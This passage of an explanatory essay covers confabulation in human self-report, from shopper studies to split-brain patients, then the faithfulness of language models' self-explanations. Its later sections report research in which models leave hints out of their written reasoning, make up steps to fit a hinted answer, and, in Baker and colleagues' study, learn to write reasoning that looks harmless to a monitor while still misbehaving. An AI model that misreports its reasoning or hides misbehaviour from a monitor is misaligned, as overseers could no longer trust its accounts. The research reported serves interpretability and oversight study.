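Only 40 per cent of participants used the full formula. Many took shortcuts that are easy to report, such as judging every home by one feature. Without the people who relied on a single feature, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues think earlier studies underestimated self-knowledge partly because they assumed that everyone used the full formula.

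They also ran the comparison Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights accurately. Their average correlation was 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' own 0.80 and 0.57. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the choosers' advantage is evidence of self-awareness.

Choosers might have used private information from a source other than introspection, such as memories of looking for a flat. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the choosers' advantage, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own insight did not predict it.

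The task also made self-knowledge easier, because the researchers gave participants a table of the possible influences and told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. The researchers randomised the order of the features but did not ask whether the order had affected anyone's choices. The results therefore don't conflict with the stocking study, since a person could know exactly how much she cares about size and still not notice that she favours whatever she looked at last.

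### When an explanation is likely to be accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately what influenced them when the real influence comes easily to mind, is a plausible cause and has few plausible rivals. They expected mistakes when the cause is the order of the options, something that failed to happen, a person's tone of voice, or anything that seems too small for its effect. They also predicted that explanations would become more stereotyped over time, as people forget the details of the situation.

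The strength of the preference also matters, since in both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments people were more likely to mention a swap when they had been more confident in their choice. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* uses the same idea to reconcile the two sets of findings. People can have reasonable access to what drives a decision, but may confidently invent an explanation when little drove it.

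| | Accurate explanation more likely | Invented explanation more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | A visible feature, such as a home's size | Position, order or a word learned earlier |
| Plausibility | The cause is one that people expect | The real cause seems absurd or trivial |
| Preference | Strong | Weak, or nearly tied |
| Time of the question | Soon after the choice | Much later |

### Reasons people never had and reasons they lost

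A false explanation can arise because the person never had access to the real reason, or because they had it and lost it. P.S.'s speaking hemisphere never received the snow scene, so asking him sooner would not have helped. The shoppers could see where each pair of stockings lay, but apparently never noticed that its position affected their choice. In the face experiment, people may well have known what they liked about a face, then forgotten the face, changed their minds or come up with new reasons to fit the photograph in their hand.

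Researchers can tell these apart by asking people to think aloud as they choose, when they have had little time to forget. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies could not show what people would report if interrupted in the middle of a decision. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes Ericsson and Simon, the best-known defenders of verbal reports, who in 1984 called such reports "a rich source of data" when combined with other evidence.

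This distinction matters for Gazzaniga's argument, because a healthy person is in the same position as P.S. only if they never had access to their real reasons. Choice blindness therefore supports his claim less than it seems to, since forgetting, trust in the experimenter and silence can explain much of it. The stocking experiment is a better parallel, but it involves an influence that few people would think to look for. For homes and films, Morris and colleagues' participants mostly knew what had mattered to them.

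Morris and colleagues suggest a way to test the cases in between. Researchers could use subtle visual cues to change how people weigh the features of an option, then ask them how their choices had changed. If people could report a shift they had no reason to expect, shared theories would be a poor explanation for their report. If they reported the same weights as before, they would be much like the shoppers.

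## Whether the sense of being one self is invented

People could invent many of the reasons they give for their actions and still be right that each of them is one person. In Big Think's *A Tale of Two Brains, Coherent and Unified*, Gazzaniga recalls patients who made up stories about what their hands had done, then concludes that a "little narrator" in the left hemisphere makes everyone feel coherent and unified. The patients' stories alone do not establish that conclusion.

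### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When a patient explains something the left hand has done, the speaking hemisphere could be inventing any of three things:

- the reason for the act, as when P.S. linked the shovel to a chicken shed
- the authorship of the act, as when a patient says "I did it" about something the speaking hemisphere did not start
- the unity of the self, so that many separate systems feel like one person

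People can be wrong about why they did something and still be right that they are one self. The shoppers who praised one of four identical pairs of stockings may have given false reasons, but nobody thinks their minds were divided. Similarly, a company spokesman who gives the wrong reason for a merger may be badly informed, but his mistake doesn't show that the company doesn't exist.

The clearest split-brain evidence about authorship is Sperry's trial in which a patient, with his eyes closed, drew a dollar sign with his left hand and said it was a question mark. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* reports that when the patient opens his eyes, he corrects himself, but may say that he doesn't know why he drew a dollar sign or that he drew it by mistake. He accepts the drawing as his own but denies that he meant to make it. Whether he is wrong depends on what he means by "I", because the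 whole patient did draw the dollar sign but the speaking hemisphere probably did not.

The face experiment gives clearer evidence, because people mistook a photograph they had rejected for the one they had chosen. However, they did so after the experimenter had misled them.

The sense of being one person seems to survive even when the speaking hemisphere neither claims nor explains an act. Soon after surgery, a patient may complain that her left hand does things she doesn't want, yet she knows that the hand is hers. J.W. drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and de Haan and colleagues report that his comments showed no insight into why. Nothing suggests that lacking an explanation made him feel less like one person.

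| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People invent reasons | The shovel, the command to walk, the stockings | How often this happens |
| People claim acts that are not theirs | The dollar sign, the swapped photographs | Whether a patient's "I" covers both hemispheres |
| People invent the unity of the self | Patients' reports that they feel unchanged | Whether the feeling is false, and what produces it |

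### The narrator and the feeling of unity

Roser and Gazzaniga (2004), in *Automatic Brains—Interpretive Minds*, make a more careful argument, starting from evidence that the brain does much of its work in separate systems, outside awareness. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks, but they don't affect how far apart people hold their fingers to match its length. The system that guides the hand seems to work separately from the one that produces what the person sees.

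People experience consciousness as a whole. Roser and Gazzaniga propose that the interpreter explains a person's perceptions, memories and actions, and ties them into a personal story, which "may be responsible" for the feeling of unity.

Discover's *The Storyteller in Your Head* goes further and calls the conviction that a self makes all our decisions "a powerful illusion", on the grounds that the brain has no boss, only a vast number of local processors. That may be true, but a system can be unified without a boss, just as a jury can reach a single verdict although no juror can give the others orders.

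Roser and Gazzaniga also discuss an explanation without a narrator. Experience may feel unified because separate processes really do combine, in the shared workspace that global workspace theory describes. The finger experiment gives this idea some support. If people have to wait briefly and match the line from memory, the illusion does change the gap between their fingers, as though what they consciously remember now guides the hand too.

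Even if a narrator produces the feeling of unity, the feeling could still be accurate. The brain also constructs the sight of a table, and the table is there. To show that unity is invented, researchers would have to show that people are less unified than they feel.

Split-brain patients are the best evidence of a mismatch between people's sense of self and what their minds can do. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* notes that they keep their usual sense of self and do not report that their visual field has shrunk. But in the laboratory, many of them cannot name or compare things that healthy people can easily. These patients have a real loss that they do not notice, but it does not follow that people with an intact corpus callosum have one too.

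It is also uncertain whether the feeling of being someone comes from the left hemisphere. P.S. spelled "Paul" when only his right hemisphere had seen the question, and de Haan and colleagues report that both hemispheres of a split-brain patient seem to recognise the patient's own face equally well. Knowing your name and face is a good part of having a self, though it is not the same as feeling unified.

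### Dennett's center of narrative gravity

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1992) compares a self to the centre of gravity of a chair. A centre of gravity is an abstraction that has a position but no mass or colour, and it helps people predict when the chair will tip over. If you stick chewing gum on the handle of a jug, the jug's centre of gravity moves without passing through the points in between. Even if a centre of gravity coincided with a particular atom, it would be a mistake to identify it with that atom. Dennett thinks searching the brain for the self is a similar mistake.

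In Dennett's account, the self is the main character in the story a person tells about their life. To show that a story can have a main character without a self to write it, he imagines an unconscious machine that prints a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". He then gives the machine wheels and a camera, and its story starts to match what happens to it. If someone hits the machine with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon describes being hit. Gilbert helps people make sense of the machine, although no self inside it invented him. Dennett suggests that a human brain also produces an autobiography without knowing it is doing so.

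Dennett calls the self a fiction in the way that a centre of gravity is a fiction, one that can still explain things. A lamp stays upright because its centre of gravity is low. Similarly, he thinks it is right to say that someone has one self if what they say and do makes best sense as the life of one character. He allows that surgery can leave a person whose behaviour makes better sense as the lives of two characters, but he doesn't think the second self is an extra thing inside the patient.

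He does agree with Gazzaniga that the normal mind is a bundle of partly independent systems. He thinks people have a modest amount of real unity and an illusion of more. His evidence includes a trick that some split-brain patients discovered for naming an object held in the left hand. If it was a pencil, for example, the patient pressed the point into the palm. Pain signals reach both hemispheres, so the speaking hemisphere learned that the object was sharp and could start guessing. The right hemisphere then signalled with a smile when the guesses got close.

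Gazzaniga suspects that healthy brains also use such tricks to stay unified, and that surgery only revealed the ability. But if healthy brains relied mainly on tricks, cutting the corpus callosum would have affected W.J. much less than it did. The tricks make up for a connection that healthy people have, so the patients are better evidence that ordinary unity is real than that it is an illusion.

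Dennett's comparison is also weak because describing a chair falsely does not move its centre of gravity, which depends on where the chair's mass is. If the self is the centre of a story, however, a false story changes the self, and P.S. became someone who chose a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. Sebo (2013) argues in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity* that Dennett made only partial use of his comparison, and that the self is a centre of psychological rather than narrative gravity. If a person's actual beliefs and wishes determine that centre, inventing a reason does not move it.

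Writers still use evidence about the reasons people give for their actions to support claims about the self. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, describes Dennett's selves as fictional unities produced by the brain's storytelling, and treats Gazzaniga's patients as the empirical basis for this view. The main example is the patient who got up in response to the command "walk" and then explained why. He may have been wrong about why he got up, but the trial gives no reason to think he was wrong about being one person.

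### What the two hemispheres still share

The case for real unity starts with the fact that both hemispheres belong to one body and lived through the same years before the operation. Dahlia Zaidel, in *A View of the World from a Split-Brain Perspective*, describes the Californian patients as having intact memories of their lives before surgery, a coordinated walk and no sign of multiple personalities. Those who had learned to cook, cycle, swim or play the piano before the operation could still do so, in some cases 30 years later.

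Zaidel argues against the possibility that one hemisphere controls everything. When patients carried out spoken commands with each hand, they had some difficulty with the left hand only. If the left hemisphere controlled both hands, she reasons, it should have managed with either. She concludes that structures below the cortex probably coordinate familiar movements. But the test shows only that the left hemisphere had trouble directing the left hand on command. It might still control more of a familiar movement such as cycling.

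The patients had much more trouble learning new skills in which each hand depends on the other, such as drawing with an Etch A Sketch, a toy with one knob for each hand. They never reached a normal level at these skills. Much of their coordination therefore seems to date from before the surgery, which makes it weaker evidence that they are unified now.

Feelings may give better evidence because they depend less on old habits. De Haan and colleagues cite scans showing activity in both hemispheres after researchers stimulated pain receptors in one hand, and similar results for taste on one side of the tongue. The brainstem, which regulates waking and arousal, is also undivided.

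If emotion also crosses between the hemispheres, a patient could truthfully report a feeling but be wrong about its cause. Suppose a frightening picture appears only in her left visual field, and the fear spreads to the speaking hemisphere but the picture does not. She might then say that the room is making her nervous. She would have invented the reason, but both hemispheres would share the fear.

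However, two subjects can share a feeling without becoming one. In a discussion of *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter describes the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan. Their parents apparently discovered that Tatiana disliked ketchup when Krista was eating it and Tatiana, who wasn't, tried to scrape it off her own tongue. The girls had the same kind of experience, yet they are two people with different tastes. Shared pain, fear and arousal make a split-brain patient far more unified than two strangers, but they can't show that the patient has a single point of view.

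### Why each hemisphere would say "I"

Patients talk about themselves as one person. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter notes that the speaking hemisphere says "I" about whatever either hemisphere does. A patient may say "I didn't mean to do that" or "I must have done it unconsciously", but never "She did it". This is awkward for Schechter's view that a patient contains two thinkers, because each ought to have some idea that the other exists.

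Schechter's answer begins with how people ordinarily tell themselves apart from others. You feel one body from the inside and move it just by intending to, and you can only observe other people's bodies. Two thinkers with the same body cannot use this contrast, because the body each one feels and moves is also the other's. They could discover that there were two of them only by theorizing, as a neuroscientist might, so each takes itself to be the whole person. Schechter says the right-hemisphere thinker can no more feel shy in front of the left-hemisphere thinker than you can feel shy in front of your own left hand.

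Each hemisphere feels fine touch from only one hand. This could make a patient suspect that they are not one self, but they are likely to blame the hand instead. Schechter told WashU that patients who can't say what they are holding in the left hand may explain that it is "kind of numb".

Many people have told Schechter that they would surely notice a second thinker in their own body. She asks how. Neither thinker can observe the other's wishes, so each can notice only that its body sometimes does things it did not intend. That happens to everyone. People struggling with addiction may quit and relapse several times in a day, and they ask what is wrong with them, not whether someone else shares their body. Split-brain patients have further reasons not to suspect a second thinker. Years of seizures have made them used to losing control, and they know that a surgeon has cut their brain.

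She also mentions a 2001 report on people whose corpus callosum had been partly destroyed by illness or injury. Some of them did seem aware of conflicting desires and intentions. This fits her account, since the remaining fibres might let one hemisphere sense what the other wants, but it fits equally well with each person having a single mind that was undecided.

Luke Roelofs, replying to Schechter, raised a better objection. Some people, such as users of Ouija boards, readily believe that another intelligence is moving their body. At least a few split-brain patients should be suggestible enough to believe it too, especially after learning what philosophers write about them. Yet one of Zaidel's patients, who knew enough about her operation to joke about it, still spoke of herself as one person when she said she was smarter than her husband because she had two brains and he had only one.

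William van Wagenen, the surgeon who performed the early operations in Rochester, described one possible exception, a patient who briefly referred to herself in the third person after surgery. But this is not the same as saying that someone else moved her hand.

Schechter convincingly explains why two thinkers would talk like one person. Her explanation removes an objection to her theory, but it is not evidence that there are two thinkers.

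### How much a report of unity proves

If two minds would talk like one, a patient's statement that she feels like one person can't tell us much. Suppose a patient with one mind would say this 95 per cent of the time, and a patient with two minds sharing a mouth would say it 90 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured them. Suppose also that, before she speaks, one mind and two are equally likely. The probability that she has one mind after she says it is

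(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.514.

Her report raised the probability from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. Asking her again would add almost nothing, because whatever made her say it the first time would make her say it again. Even ten fully independent reports like hers would raise the probability only to about 63 per cent.

The result depends on how often a patient with two minds would report being one. De Haan and colleagues think it unlikely that a conscious right hemisphere would never have made itself known. Someone who shares that view might estimate 30 per cent instead of 90, and a single report of being one would then raise the probability of one mind to 76 per cent. Schechter's argument is a reason to keep that estimate closer to 90.

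Other observations could be much more informative. The table starts from equal odds each time, and all its percentages are again illustrative. The last two rows use the proposed scanner test of free choice among four options:

| Observation | Chance with one mind | Chance with two minds | Probability of one mind afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel like one person" | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| "Someone else is in here" | 5% | 10% | 33% |
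| The hemispheres' choices match | 95% | 25% | 79% |
| The hemispheres' choices differ | 5% | 75% | 6% |

A report of feeling like one self is weak evidence because both hypotheses predict it. The scanner test gives stronger evidence because the hypotheses predict different results, as long as the options are arbitrary.

In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter uses the example of emailing a customer service department without knowing whether the same person answers each time. Replies that show an understanding of all your messages together may come from one person, or from several who share their notes. If each reply shows an understanding of only one message, you are probably dealing with several people. You would learn more from the content of the replies than from asking "Are you one person?"

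Healthy people's reports of unity are no better as evidence than those of split-brain patients. If an interpreter makes everyone feel unified, people will say that they are one self whether or not it is true. Neither Gazzaniga nor his critics can therefore use the feeling to show whether unity is invented or real.

Researchers could instead test how the interpreter affects the sense of being one self. If the interpreter produces both causal explanations and this sense, damage that stops someone from working out causes should also weaken the sense. Researchers could also ask split-brain patients after each movement whether it felt intended, and compare the answers for movements started by each hemisphere. A more direct test would be possible in a patient whose right hemisphere could spell, as P.S.'s could. While he explained aloud why "I" had picked the shovel, an experimenter could ask his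 left hand to spell who had picked it. The answer "me" would be consistent with one mind or two, but "me, not him" would be very hard to explain if he had only one.

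## Whether language models' explanations of themselves are confabulated

The explanations that language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) give for their answers are weak evidence of what caused those answers, just as split-brain patients' reports of unity are weak evidence that their minds are unified. A model's training text contains many human explanations, so the model can produce a sensible reason whether or not it has any access to what caused the answer.

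### Answering and then explaining

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next one, it passes all the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability to every possible next token. Nobody programs the steps in between, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that models learn their own strategies in training and that the company does not understand how they do most of what they do.

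Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model writes "Austin", and the user asks why. The model then continues a longer text made up of the question, the answer and the request for a reason. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the resulting explanation is an output like any other and cannot reveal how the model reached its answer. Such replies can mislead users. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was.

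While a language model writes an explanation of its answer, it can draw on its activations from earlier in the text, including the point where it chose the answer. Sarkar's conclusion depends on the premise that nothing about the computation behind the answer is available to the computation behind the explanation, and that premise is too strong. The cause of the answer may be available, but only experiments can show whether the explanation uses it.

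Researchers can sometimes find the real cause of an answer by looking inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 for the Dallas question. Lindsey's team found activity representing Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it wrote "Austin". When they replaced that activity with a pattern representing California, the model answered "Sacramento".

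So "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would be a faithful explanation. But the model could write it without consulting its activations because, as Šekrst points out, training alone could make the explanation match the computation. As with Nisbett and Wilson's readers, a correct explanation is not enough to show self-awareness.

### Who compares models with the interpreter

In an appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw what they call "a speculative analogy" to Gazzaniga's interpreter. They are careful not to claim that models think like people. The similarity they see is that brains and models both run many processes at once, but the account of those processes is a single series of steps.

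When a hint causes a model's answer but the model's written reasoning never mentions the hint, Šekrst calls this structurally "analogous" to a split-brain patient whose left hemisphere explains what the right hemisphere did. Sarkar thinks even "rationalisation" is too generous a word for models' explanations, because it implies that the models have reflected on their reasons.

"Confabulation" fits models imperfectly too. A confabulated account is sincere but not based on the facts it is supposed to report. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model is sincere, but they can test whether its account is based on those facts. They usually ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the causes that produced the behaviour.

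Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Changing a stated step should change the answer, and the answer should depend on the stated reasoning, not on an unstated motive. The explanation should include every cause that mattered, and the reasoning should be sound. The soundness condition is odd, because a model that reasoned badly and reported that reasoning accurately would have given a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, yet they call the four conditions jointly necessary.

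Many researchers assume that models explain themselves faithfully. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers about models that write out their reasoning. In 21.7 per cent of them, and in 14 of the 35 medical papers, the main claims relied on that reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The classifier was imperfect, and people who rated 100 of the papers on a five-level scale came within one level of its answer 80 per cent of the time.

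### Hints that models do not mention

The simplest test of whether a model's explanation is faithful is to add a known influence on its answer and check whether that influence appears in the explanation. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice prompts in which the correct answer to every example question had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. In their written reasoning, both models argued in detail for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. Position also influenced Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who did not mention it either.

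Those models are obsolete, and newer ones, trained to reason at length before they answer, do better but still leave a lot out. In 2025 Chen and colleagues put a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Barez and colleagues report that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Šekrst summarises the same study as finding well under 20 per cent, which does not match these overall figures. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the training in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's rate differs so much between the two studies that it must depend heavily on the hints or the scoring.

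A model that leaves a hint out of its explanation has not necessarily invented a reason. A student who glances at the answer in the back of the book and then solves the problem properly can describe the working honestly without mentioning the glance. Zaman and Srivastava have warned that hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are.

Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps ending in 4, but tracing its computation showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 as an intermediate value because that would lead to 4. It made up a step to fit the answer, much as P.S. made up a reason for choosing the shovel.

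P.S. explained his choice after making it, but a model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so the reasoning can be part of the cause. Its contribution varies. Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and it still answered 12. Tutek and colleagues removed the information behind individual steps from a model and found that some steps affected the answer and others did not. Pfau and colleagues found that meaningless filler tokens could help models solve problems they had previously failed. A model probably needs its written steps more on hard problems than on easy ones, so researchers have to test faithfulness task by task.

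Training can also make reasoning less faithful. Baker and colleagues rewarded models partly for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the models learned to write such reasoning while continuing to misbehave. From the outside, this looks more like lying than confabulation.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The best-known example of a model misdescribing its own method comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues explain that several processes ran in parallel. Some parts of the model acted like a lookup table, with entries such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", while others calculated the sum.

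When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: 6 plus 9 is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9, which gives 95. This was a good explanation of how to add, but it left out the lookup table. Barez and colleagues class it as incomplete, and it was also false if no part of the model carried a 1.

Someone who had never seen inside the model would have given the same explanation, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict if the speaker relies on a shared theory of how people add. But the question was ambiguous, as it may have been for P.S., because "How did you get that?" can be a request to show that the answer is right. The example shows that a model can misdescribe its method, but it involves only one sum and one small model from 2024, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

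Success at a task is a poor guide to whether a model's explanation is correct. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested models on two technical tasks. In the first, they tried to improve the output of a compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions. They could see little of what was happening inside the compiler, and their changes often worked although their explanations were wrong. In the second, they chose the settings used to train a machine-learning system. They could see more of that system, and they often explained the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The success rate was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations on the compiler task and 30 points lower on the settings task. The models were explaining outside systems, so the study does not test self-knowledge.

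### Inserting a concept to see whether the model notices

Failures like these do not rule out that models have some real access to their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for such access by changing those states directly and asking the models whether they noticed. As with P.S., the experimenter knew the cause and had not told the subject.

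Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust". Subtracting its average activations for other words left a pattern that represented dust. Lindsey then told the model that an experimenter might insert "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations and asked what it detected.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something and correctly named the concept. It had to report the insertion before writing the concept word, because otherwise it might have read its own output, as a patient might look at what the left hand had drawn.

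Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect a thought. A model that was guessing would sometimes have raised a false alarm and would hardly ever have named the right concept, so the successes are probably real. To check whether the inserted patterns just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions whose answer was no, and it did not say yes to these any more often.

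Still, the 20 per cent figure comes from the best combination of layer and strength that Lindsey found, with a prompt that told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the inserted concept.

Some of the failures closely resemble those of split-brain patients. After Lindsey inserted the concept "ocean", the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept had affected the same reply that contained the denial. Even successful answers included details, such as how the thought felt, that nobody could check and that the model may have made up.

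Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the swapped photographs. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident, whereas most people in the photograph study had defended a choice they never made. Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but first inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the point where the word appeared. This time the model said it had intended the word. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal state and not only on the text, so Lindsey could mislead it by changing that state.

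Later studies suggest that models are better at detecting an inserted concept than at identifying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a replication by Lederman and Mahowald in which models that anyone can download could detect that something unusual had happened, but often confabulated what the concept was. The title of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes the same point.

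That study also includes a version of Nisbett and Wilson's observer test, in which one model reads a transcript of another model's conversation and judges whether a researcher had inserted a thought. The transcript contains no evidence of an insertion, so a model that judges its own case better than an observer does must be using something besides the text.

An explanation comes after the event, so it matters whether a model can still detect a concept that researchers inserted earlier in the conversation. *Latent Introspection* (2026) concludes that models can, based on tests in which researchers inserted a concept into one exchange and asked about it in the next.

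Šekrst also mentions a study by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than stronger models trained on records of that behaviour. Morris and colleagues similarly found that people know what mattered in their own choices better than observers do.

Šekrst is not reassured, arguing that the left-hemisphere interpreter also mixes occasional real access with fluent invention, and that nobody reading a model's answers can tell which is which. The second point is fair. But Šekrst also writes that models confidently report concepts nobody inserted. In Lindsey's control trials, the versions of Claude that Anthropic had released to the public did not do this, though some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusing requests, did.

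### Nothing has been cut

Surgery kept the snow scene from P.S.'s speaking hemisphere, but no one has cut anything in a language model. If there was a hint, it is usually still in the text that the model processes while it explains itself. Missing information therefore cannot be why it leaves the hint out. This is the biggest difference between a model and the interpreter, though there are others:

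| | P.S. and the interpreter | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the explanation | A different hemisphere from the one that acted | The same network, run again |
| Whether the cause can reach it | The snow scene could not | Often yes, through the text or earlier activations |
| Where a plausible reason comes from | General knowledge and the sight of the left hand's choice | Human explanations in the training text and the model's own answer |
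| Sincerity | Likely, since the speaking hemisphere had nothing to hide | Unknown, and training can reward concealment |
| How researchers can check | A few patients and a handful of quoted answers | Thousands of trials and direct changes to internal states |

The cause of a model's answer is often available to it when it writes its explanation, so a model that doesn't mention a hint is more like the shoppers than like P.S. Researchers have to check in each case whether the explanation was based on the cause.

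Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard of evidence for deciding whether models' explanations of themselves are confabulated. In the supporting experiment, the researcher added a sentence to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three small, publicly downloadable models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models credited the expert in 0.4, 1.8 and 6.4 per cent of cases.

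These low rates are partly due to the method, since the question ended with "Because", which invites an argument for the option, and the answers stopped after 48 tokens. The more basic difficulty is that when an explanation doesn't mention the expert's opinion, the computation that produced it may have used the opinion without naming it, or may never have used it.

Researchers who look inside a model for the answer usually offer one of three kinds of evidence. They may find that a few components have most of the effect on the explanation, or that copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage changes it. Or they may show that the hint can be read off the activations. Eftekharizadeh argues that each result could arise for reasons that have nothing to do with the hint. The remedy is to repeat the same procedure with the identity of the hint removed or scrambled, and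 to count only the difference:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀).

I_C is a change to the model's representation of the hint, and I₀ is the matching change with the identity scrambled. Δ measures how far each change moves the explanation, where 1 is the effect of actually replacing the hint with a different one.

Copying activations from a run with the original hint gave an effect of 0.194. In the control, copying them from a run with a different hint gave 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from copying anything at all.

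In Llama-3.2-3B, the hint could be read almost perfectly from the activations. Erasing its representation had an effect of 0.0028, but the scrambled version produced about 70 per cent of that, so about 0.0008 was specific to the hint. This is less than a thousandth of the effect of changing the hint itself.

None of the three models met the standard. A fourth, smaller model met it on one test, but the real change in that test was roughly three to twelve times as large as the changes in the controls, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes that access to the cause is "not established" rather than absent.

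That caution is right, because the experiment could easily have missed real access. It changed one representation at a single point in the text and left the sentence about the expert in place for the model to read again. The standard is more useful than this first result because, like same-hemisphere trials with split-brain patients, it rules out more ordinary explanations before anyone draws a conclusion. It would also be a good test for larger models, since the ones in this study were tiny by current standards.

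### Putting internal states into words

Another approach is to have a separate system describe a model's internal states. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which uses two adapted copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards them when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. For several Claude models, including Opus 4.6, the reconstructions capture about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation among activations.

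Šekrst and Geld object that a description of an activation can be false even when the activation is reconstructed well from it. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of this description may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If the second half were wrong, perhaps because the model was actually estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score might barely change.

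Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support the objection. Removing a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction most. But removing a false claim related to the text did more damage than removing an unrelated one, so the system gave some credit to false claims that were close to the truth. The rate of invented details also did not fall during training. All of these claims were about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check, and not about what the model was doing with it.

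Šekrst and Geld compare the verbaliser with the left-hemisphere interpreter because both interpret something after the event. But unlike P.S.'s speaking hemisphere, the verbaliser receives the model's internal state, or at least one layer of it. Its training doesn't push it to be right about what that state does.

The method's developers know this, and recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking them in other ways, as they did themselves. For example, one description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" in the description and used the two versions to adjust the model's activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept such checks, but point out that they are hardest to make when they matter most, such as when a model may be hiding something and nobody knows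 the truth.

One proposal is for researchers to report what identifies a state separately from claims about what it does, and to require stronger evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. Researchers would also test a sample of those claims by changing the state and watching what the model does. For example, if an activation is the model's decision to soften bad news, suppressing it should make the model deliver the news more bluntly.

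## What a single stated goal shows about an AI system with several drives

When users ask an AI system what it is trying to achieve overall, it may name one goal, such as being helpful. But training could leave a system with several drives, internal influences that push its behaviour towards different outcomes, and the system may not be able to report them all. The goal it names might then fit only some of its behaviour.

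### How a system could come to have several drives

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as a theory of human values, is the clearest account of how this could happen. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have formed and that only certain situations activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds by strengthening the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. Over time, this creates a "friendship-shard", which makes the person more likely to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

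*Shard Theory*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, extends the idea to artificial networks. When training rewards an output, it strengthens the circuits that produced it, so they are more likely to activate again in similar situations. A chatbot rewarded for agreeing with users in conversation and for passing tests when it writes code might acquire one shard for each, and neither would be a general wish to be helpful.

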